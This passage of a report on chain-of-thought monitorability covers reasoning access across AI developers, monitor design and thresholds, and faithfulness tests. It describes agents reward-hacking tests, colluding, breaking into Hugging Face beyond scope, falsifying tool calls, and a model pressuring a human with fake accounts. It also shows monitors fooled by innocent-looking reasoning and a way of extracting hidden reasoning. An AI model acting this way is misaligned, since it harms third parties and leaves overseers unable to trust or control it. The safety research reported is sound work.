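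## Who gets to read the reasoning

The argument's second premise is that the overseer can read the chain of thought. This holds for the companies that develop the leading commercial models, but mostly not for anyone else, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not return the raw text through their APIs, even to customers who pay for it.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
| --- | --- |
| The developer | The raw text |
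| A customer using the API | A token count, usually an encrypted record and, on request, a summary |
| An end user of the customer's product | The answer and anything else the customer chooses to show, such as a summary or short progress updates |
| An outside evaluator | The raw text of some models, by agreement with the developer |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | The raw text |

Developers use their access for research as well as monitoring. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures how often the model's chain of thought includes thoughts about how it is being graded or monitored, and gives a few examples. Excerpts like these, which the developer selects, are most of what the public sees of closed models' raw reasoning.

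### One response from a Claude model

In an example from Anthropic, a customer asks Claude Fable 5.1 to find and fix the cause of a login test that fails after an hour. Partway through the task, the model returns a passage of reasoning, a progress update and a tool call that edits a file. By default, the customer can read only the tool call.

The reasoning block arrives with an empty text field and a "signature" field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software makes the edit and sends the result back with the unchanged block. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and puts the reasoning back into the prompt, so the model can continue where it stopped. The server ignores anything the customer writes in the text field.

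*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, explains why Anthropic sends customers reasoning they can't read. The company's server often does not keep a conversation between requests, and some customers use a mode in which the company retains none of their data. The customer's software therefore stores the conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, and sends it back with each request. Encryption keeps the customer from reading or changing the reasoning, although its length still reveals roughly how much the model wrote. A no-retention mode presumably limits the developer as well, because it can run a monitor while the model works but has no stored text to check if a problem comes to light a month later.

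Customers can see more than the default by setting the display to "summarized" or "updates". With "summarized", a different model writes a summary of the reasoning, which the reasoning model never sees. With "updates", the reasoning stays empty but customers can read the progress update. In the login example, they would read that the code never renews an expired credential and that the model is about to fix this, which is a summary of a longer note. Claude models up to Opus 4.6 return a summary of the reasoning unless the customer turns it off.

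Anthropic also redacts some passages of reasoning for safety, and the customer receives an encrypted block instead. A customer who monitors an agent through summaries could therefore miss some of the passages that matter most.

A customer might instead ask the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer. On six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, this request may end in a refusal with the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells these customers to read the thinking blocks, which contain at most a summary of the reasoning.

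### OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

The other two companies have similar arrangements:

| Models | Reasoning readable by default | Readable on request | Encrypted copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent Claude models | None | Summary or progress updates | With every reasoning block |
| OpenAI's hosted models | None | Summary | On request |
| Gemini models | None | Summary | With every thought step |
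| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model | Raw text | Raw text | None |

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI can store a conversation, including the reasoning, on its own servers, or send encrypted reasoning to customers who cannot allow that storage. A customer in the forum thread *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?* uses the encrypted copy because of a no-retention arrangement. Google offers the same choice, so either its server manages the encrypted records, which it calls thought signatures, or the customer resends them all unchanged. Google also counts reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens, and one of its sample records lists 297 reasoning tokens and 171 answer tokens.

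Customers who ask for a reasoning summary do not always get one. In another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, several developers report empty reasoning items. One found that summaries usually appeared before text answers but were often missing when the model called a tool. Those omissions matter because models act through tool calls, and an overseer most needs an explanation when the model acts. These are anecdotes about old models, however, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem.

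Whoever runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, because they generate it on their own machine. People who use gpt-oss on someone else's servers can read the reasoning only if the host passes it on. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the raw text unless the request excludes it. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer the raw text "for the time being".

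### Distillation and preserved thinking

Anthropic hides the reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another's. A chain of thought is especially useful for this because it shows the steps as well as the answer. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page, says that some developers distill models without permission and on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic adds that a model trained this way can gain new abilities without Anthropic's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Hiding the reasoning therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as safety. The company does not say how much more a rival learns from the reasoning than from answers alone.

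Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning hidden. The server decrypts a block whenever a customer sends it back, so a user could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before the block. Since 31 August 2026 Anthropic has enforced "preserved thinking", a check that ties each block to its conversation. The server compares the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages with those in place when the block was produced. If anything has changed, the server returns an error or, if the customer prefers, drops the block and the model continues without it.

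The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since the end of August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation in new accounts. (Its documents disagree about whether Mythos 5.1 has the check.)

Anthropic also makes each block readable only by the model that wrote it and certain others, most of them more capable. Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning, for example, but not the other way around. A customer who switches from Fable to Opus in the middle of a task therefore loses the reasoning so far. Anthropic aims to keep its most advanced models' reasoning away from weaker models with weaker safeguards.

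On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account. If someone sends it from any other account, the API drops it and continues without an error. This makes it harder for distillers to carry on from a new account after Anthropic has banned the old one.

These rules interfere with some legitimate software. Programs for long tasks often condense the early part of a conversation, or insert a reminder and delete it on the next request. Anthropic counts both as edits if the customer's own software makes them, and offers replacements that run on its servers. The check also stops researchers from changing a question while keeping the reasoning that followed it, one way to test how much the reasoning affects the answer.

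Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder to compare different companies' models. When OpenAI measured monitorability, the outside models it included all gave access to their full chain of thought. They were Claude 3.7 Sonnet (by then an old model), Kimi K2 Thinking, and a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

### The customer's objection

Customers can object that they depend on reasoning they have paid for but cannot inspect. If a company's agent deletes the wrong database, the company has to explain this to its own users, and the best record of why it happened may be a reasoning block that the company has but cannot read.

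One reply is that encryption protects private data. Anthropic points out that reasoning can contain private information that nobody sees when they look through a transcript. An employee could post a transcript in a public bug report without knowing that the reasoning repeats a client's home address.

Until recently, a stranger could have sent that block to the API from another account. In May 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks from other people's accounts, probably because each company used a single key for everyone. The author urged both companies to stop accepting them. Anthropic replied at the time that it saw no security implications, but it has since tied the blocks of four models to accounts.

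Privacy is a good reason to stop strangers from using a reasoning block, but not to stop its owner from reading it. If the employee could read the reasoning, they could delete the address before posting. The main remaining argument for hiding reasoning from the customer who paid for it is distillation, and this argument is weaker for customers the developer has vetted. Yet even the verified organisations that use Mythos 5.2 cannot get the raw text through any display setting.

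### What a summary can lose

A customer who monitors an agent through summaries depends on the summarising model to include any incriminating part. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. But if a model writes 5,000 words about repairing a program and two sentences about faking a test result, an otherwise accurate summary might omit the two sentences. A summary can also make garbled reasoning look orderly. Customers would then not notice if the raw text drifted from readable English, as Korbak and colleagues fear it might.

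The closest thing to a measurement comes from METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave agents a main task and a secret side task. The main task might be to look up how many people voted in an Austrian election, and the side task to install a software package with a known security flaw. Other models acted as monitors and knew only about the main task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, then counted how many successful side tasks the monitors caught:

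| Agent | Form of the reasoning | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high effort | Raw | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summarised | 72% | 78% |

METR corrected these figures in July 2026, but the list of findings at the top of its post still gives the older gain of more than 50 points for GPT-5.

With raw reasoning, the share of side tasks that the monitors missed fell from 48% to 20%. With summaries, it fell only from 28% to 22%. The smaller drop could mean that summaries lose evidence, but there are other explanations. The monitors already caught Claude often without its reasoning, so the runs they missed may have been the hardest. METR also warns that the two rows are not directly comparable because they include different mixes of runs. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models read GPT-5's raw reasoning. A better test would give the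 same monitors the raw and the summarised reasoning from the same runs.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study by Algaba and colleagues that examined how much summaries and full traces help a reader predict whether a model's answer is correct. The benefit of each varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt. A summary that is adequate for one monitor may therefore be inadequate for another. However, spotting sabotage is a different task from spotting a wrong answer, so these findings may not apply to it.

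End users who see only the answer often miss influences that the reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions that came with misleading hints. The answer did not mention the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure was over 90%. The reverse, where only the answer mentioned the hint, occurred just 0.5% of the time.

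A model's report on its own work is no substitute for its reasoning either. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often downplayed or left out its cheating in its summaries for users, even though it called the same behaviour cheating in its chain of thought. These summaries were part of the model's answer, not the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns.

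### What outside evaluators have read

Some outside evaluators get raw reasoning that customers do not, but their access depends on what each developer agrees to. In its monitoring experiment, METR had raw reasoning from GPT-5 but only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it had the full chain of thought for Sonnet 4.5 and two other Claude models but not for GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Neither organisation could therefore compare the two companies' models on equal terms.

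The terms of access can also restrict which tests an evaluator runs. OpenAI could not provide METR with raw reasoning through the version of its API that retains no data. METR did not want to leave copies of its private tasks on OpenAI's servers, so it used only tasks that were already public.

METR had broader access in a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A second exercise ran from August to October.

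In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, again with access to the model's raw reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". AISI's findings about the same model suggest that it could also read OpenAI's raw reasoning by the summer.

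Less is public about the access given to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that a 2025 study by the two organisations relied heavily on access to the models' chain of thought. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking in early 2026. Its short accounts of the assessments of the two OpenAI models give the results but don't say whether Apollo read the raw reasoning.

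Apollo Research argues that even the raw text is not enough, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its *All Governances Papers* therefore calls for "white-box" access, which would let evaluators examine and alter a model's internal states.

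## How reasoning is used to catch and explain misbehaviour

Developers, and outside evaluators given access, read a model's raw reasoning to catch misbehaviour during or soon after a run, and to find out later why something went wrong. The second use is much more demanding because the reasoning has to give a correct account of the causes, whereas a sign that the run deserves a closer look is enough to catch misbehaviour.

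### A monitor at work

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates refunds. Three tests fail because the function returns $17.38, $22.11 and $9.61 instead of $17.50, $22.00 and $9.50. The agent adds a line that rounds every refund to the nearest 50 cents. All three tests now pass, but the original fault is still there, and a customer who is owed $13.20 can no longer get that amount.

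In its reasoning, the agent has written that it cannot find the fault, that the expected amounts all happen to be multiples of 50 cents, and that rounding will make the tests pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work the check is supposed to measure. Someone who reads only the new line of code could take it for the shop's pricing policy.

The monitor receives the task, the agent's commands and their output, and the agent's reasoning, along with a question such as whether the agent did the intended work or exploited the test. It returns a score. In *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026), the scores run from 0 for an honest solution to 1 for a clear exploit.

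Interpreting a monitor's score requires a threshold. Shiromani and Richter ran their monitors on runs in which an agent had solved its task honestly, and set each threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that the monitor would wrongly flag about 5% of honest runs. The scores come in coarse steps, however, and the actual rate for their main monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 8.4%. Its threshold was 0.30, while the threshold for GPT-5.4, which judged runs by a different agent, was 0.97. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as a flag only if it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

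The developer decides what happens after the monitor flags something. If the monitor reads the reasoning while the agent works, the software can stop the agent before its next command. If the monitor reads finished runs, it can pass the flagged ones to a stronger model or a person. In the refund case, a reviewer would find the remark about multiples of 50 cents, confirm that the shop has no such policy and reject the repair.

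### How OpenAI measured monitorability

The study by Guan and colleagues, which OpenAI published in December 2025, has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

| Type | What the evaluators do | What the monitor has to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model behaves differently | Evidence of what changed the behaviour |
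| Process | Have experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems it requires | Which way the model took |
| Outcome-property | Check some property of the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task | Whether the result has that property |

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. They call this score g-mean² because it is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 bad cases and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

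Intervention evaluations have to estimate how often a hint caused the model's answer, because its effect on any single answer cannot be observed directly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this by running the model on each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 24 times with the hint and 6 times without. The hint then accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers, or three quarters, and the model would probably have given the other 6 anyway. The score takes this fraction into account because a monitor cannot be expected to find traces of the hint in answers that the hint did not affect.

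Results from thirty runs can vary a lot by chance. The original study kept every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it, which happens about half the time even when the hint has no real effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and the other 40% to calculate the score.

The correction overturned an apparent finding that monitorability fell late in a training run. The finding came from a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. By late in the run, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little to detect. The researchers read samples and found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones hinted at in the test.

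Since the study, OpenAI has published results on the full set of evaluations for two later models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also added results to the system cards for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking and measured o1 on the evaluations that do not involve tools.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

In the December study, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI calls most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", with exceptions such as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low.

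In separate work with coding agents, OpenAI found that the agents often wrote things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught cheating that a monitor of actions alone missed. OpenAI expects this advantage to grow as agents do more complex work. A bug planted by an agent in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to notice that the agent wrote about planting it.

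Some of the advantage in the December study probably comes from what it tested. An intervention evaluation tests whether a monitor can identify why the model changed its behaviour, and an answer of "C" doesn't show whether a hint led to it. When the question is whether an agent cheated, its commands may be enough. Shiromani and Richter examined 1,095 hacks from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of command-line coding tasks, and found that about 77% were evident from the actions. They also cite a result from the dataset's creators, in which removing the reasoning lowered the chance that a monitor scored a random hack above a random honest run only from 0.97 to 0.92.

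Detecting the remaining 23% of hacks depended almost entirely on the reasoning, and the researchers' main monitor caught 96% of them when it could read that reasoning. The figure is high partly because the researchers chose hacks that one monitor had caught with the reasoning and another had missed without it. Still, the result shows that a small average gain can hide a large gain on the cases where a developer most needs the reasoning.

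Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes a security simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of these violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

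The figures come from OpenAI's system card, which doesn't explain them or give the number of runs. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that the monitor would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the raw reasoning. A single simulation of unknown size cannot outweigh the December study, but it is a good reason for a developer to test each monitor with and without the reasoning before relying on it.

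OpenAI found that models which reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. It also trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of computing power and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

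These results suggest that a monitor will do worst on requests where the model writes the least reasoning, and an adaptive model itself determines how much it writes for each request.

A stronger monitor can only partly compensate for less informative reasoning, because it still needs the relevant information. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, and letting the monitor reason for longer helped more when it could read the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

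*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) applied g-mean² to models that had learned to exploit badly specified rewards. The highest score was 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a coin flip, and the monitor failed mostly by missing hacks. On coding tasks, a stronger monitor helped when the reasoning contained a draft of the solution that it could check. It did not help on a task in which the models had become biased judges, because their reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

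### False alarms and innocent-looking reasoning

A monitor with a good g-mean² can still raise far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.72 reads 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. It catches 80 of the bad runs but also wrongly flags 10% of the 99,900 good ones, which is 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 126 is correct. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones has the same g-mean² but would raise 19,980 false alarms on the same runs. The metric does not account for how common misbehaviour is, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many people are needed to review the flags.

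Raising the threshold for flagging a run reduces false alarms but lets more bad runs through. A developer can instead have a slower, more expensive monitor reread the flagged runs. That works only if the first monitor flagged the bad runs, and it can miss those whose reasoning looks innocent.

Shiromani and Richter tested how much a monitor's verdict depends on what the agent says it intends. They gave their monitor the same hacks, with the actions unchanged but with reasoning that made the work look honest. On the hacks that actions alone did not reveal, the monitor's catch rate fell from 96% to 4%. In a random sample of all the hacks, it fell only from 98% to 73%, because most were obvious from the actions. They conclude that developers should report a monitor's accuracy separately for cases where it needs the reasoning.

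The researchers supplied the innocent-looking text after the runs had finished, so the experiment does not show that agents mislead monitors this well on their own. When they told live agents to cheat on 27 tasks, a monitor adjusted to each model's honest runs caught all 127 hacks, though 13 only narrowly. Still, the larger failure suggests that a monitor can be misled when it relies on the agent's own account. In the refund example, if the agent had written that the shop rounds its refunds, a monitor would have needed the shop's actual policy to tell that this was false. Shiromani and Richter likewise found that most of their attempts to improve the monitor's instructions did little, while information from outside the record helped more.

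### Finding out why an agent failed

Debugging starts after someone knows that something went wrong, so there is no threshold to set and false alarms matter less. The main danger is that the investigator accepts a wrong explanation.

The explanation is often simple. In Martin's customer support test, Opus 5.5 left tool calls inside its reasoning. Someone who saw only the answers would know that an action was missing, but a reader of the reasoning would see that the model had chosen the action and would look for the fault in the prompt.

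Reasoning can also reveal that the task is flawed. The refund agent's remark about multiples of 50 cents shows that the shop's tests are too weak, and a developer who saw the same remark during training would know to fix the tests before they rewarded more rounding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has a real example from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified security flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. One of OpenAI's agents worked out that its task was impossible because the program throws away the output that the flaw affects.

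The benchmark's paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this kind of problem and can't be exploited through the specified flaw. METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. A developer who searches the reasoning for complaints about impossible tasks may therefore prevent misbehaviour as well as improve the benchmark.

If the reasoning leaves the cause unclear, an investigator can question the model. OpenAI tried this by keeping the original conversation and reasoning in context and adding a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned at low effort. The improvement was larger when the monitor saw the new reasoning as well as the model's reply. OpenAI infers that the models were less forthcoming in their answers to the user than in their chains of thought. It calls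 the results preliminary.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

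The messages showed how the agents divided up the work. The reasoning showed what an agent wrote when it was not addressing the others, and this helped most with motive. An outsider might guess that agents broke into a site full of datasets to steal the answers. METR concluded that they were primarily trying to learn about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. It had an AI model classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

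| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs to about 30%. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the table supports only a difference in emphasis between them.

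Without the agents' reasoning and messages, it would also be hard to understand why they attacked another company when they already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and could have submitted it for a perfect score. Instead they spent days on larger schemes, because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running that check.

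Many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched a sample for agents that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task, and found none. A developer therefore could not have prevented the attack just by stating the rules more clearly.

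A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's datasets as malicious and decided to stay away, which a log of commands would barely show. METR's search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

All this text existed during the attack, but explicit reasoning gives useful warning only if a person or system reads it early enough to act. The agents kept their access until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. METR's investigation did not examine whether a monitor was reading the reasoning at the time, because its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

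### What the transcripts could not settle

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified tool calls, so the transcript does not match what actually ran. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR cannot rule out having missed subtler ones.

In this respect the reasoning was better evidence than the actions. Agents remarked in their reasoning when a falsified call had worked, and METR's search found no sign that they had tried to manipulate the reasoning. Investigators needed the reasoning to check the log of actions, which they usually treat as the more factual record.

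Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

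GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, and made up about 5% of the agents. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. METR reports that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, although they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. This reassuring result is weaker because it depends on an AI reader that tended to be charitable about deception. OpenAI's own researchers had the same impression, but their search was still in progress.

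Even people who read the raw text could not always understand it. Many passages were clipped notes, such as "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", which an agent wrote while deciding whether to end its run early to gain information for the other agents. METR marks some of its interpretations as guesses. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 raw excerpts, and METR had to paraphrase others, so outside readers can see less of the original text.

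The transcripts also could not show how the agents came to behave this way. The agents often helped one another in ways that set back their own tasks, and wrote that they wanted to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but METR's terms did not cover training.

A model's stated motive may also not be its real one. AISI tested this after an incident in August 2026, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into other people's software and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue. The model justified the attack by concluding that its targets were simulated. AISI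 then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

If the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, strong evidence that the target was real should have made attacks less common. The model may not have believed the edited summary. But when AISI asked, it also agreed that the attack would be harmful, and then went ahead. An investigator with only the original transcript might have blamed a misunderstanding and recommended clearer instructions, which made no difference in AISI's test. METR could not test the motives it found in the Hugging Face transcripts in the same way, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

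## Whether the written reasoning reports what drove the answer

When AISI corrected Mythos 5's stated belief that its targets were simulated, the model attacked just as often. Results like this count against the strong form of the argument's third premise, that a chain of thought faithfully reports what caused the behaviour. Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chain of thought to be monitorable.

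A model's written reasoning can misreport what caused its answer and still show that the model did not work the answer out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an invented example in which a model faces a maths problem it cannot solve, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but any reader can tell that the model did not solve the problem.

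Reasoning can also report accurately why a model acted and still give a monitor no sign of a problem. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups because it has mistaken them for temporary files. It writes that the folder holds temporary files and that deleting them will free space. That is why it acted, but to a monitor that cannot see the files, the deletion will look like routine cleanup.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful account. They expect the text to describe the important causes and how they led to the answer, but not every internal computation. Their running example is finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

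| Condition | What it requires | How an answer about the triangle could violate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal relevance | Each written step affects the answer | The model still answers 30 cm after someone reverses a step |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the written steps | The prompt contains a wrong total, 32 cm, and the model copies it |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | The model copies the total without mentioning the prompt |
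| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning | The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm |

Soundness is an odd fit with the other criteria, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement. Researchers mostly test completeness by adding a hint to the question, and test causal relevance and dependence by editing the reasoning.

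### The hint test

The hint test resembles OpenAI's intervention evaluations. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and the clue always points to an option the model did not choose at first. The model switches to the hinted option on 300 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the clue in 75 of those cases. The raw rate is 75 / 300 = 25%.

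As in OpenAI's evaluations, some of the switches would have happened without the clue. If the model also switches 30 times to each of the two remaining options, chance probably explains about 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted option, and the clue caused the other 270. If all 75 mentions are among those 270, the corrected rate is 75 / 270, or about 28%.

This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. They may not when the clue points to the right answer, since a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try. METR avoided the problem by using questions that asked for a number instead of a choice and that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

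Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of the test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they had picked. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this result rules out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

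Those were ordinary chat models that researchers had prompted to reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of clue. When a clue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the chains of thought in Chen's study were longer when they left out the clue than when they mentioned it, so the models did not omit it simply to keep their reasoning short.

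### The editing test

In an editing test, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model in four ways. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the text, or replaced all of it with dots.

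In one of their questions, 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. It multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the altered figure, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer to this question therefore depended on the written reasoning.

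How often that was true varied widely between tasks. In the table below, the scores for the two edits range from 0 (the edit never changes the answer) to 1 (it always does), averaged over the places where the researchers made the edit.

| Task | Cutting the reasoning short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
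| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the easy science questions, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote anything. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly made it more accurate, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

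Replacing the reasoning with dots worked no better than leaving it out, as in Google's 2022 experiments. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on the written reasoning, presumably because they could do the tasks without it.

If an answer stays the same however the written reasoning is edited, that does not prove the reasoning is false, because a capable model may solve an easy sum internally and then write out the method it used. A changed answer does not prove the reasoning is true either, because a model that takes its answer from a clue may invent steps that lead to that answer and then rely on them. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each edit as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof of faithfulness.

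*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four of these edits across languages and argues that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer resources. This fits the earlier pattern, in which models relied most on written reasoning for tasks that were hard for them.

### Results on newer models

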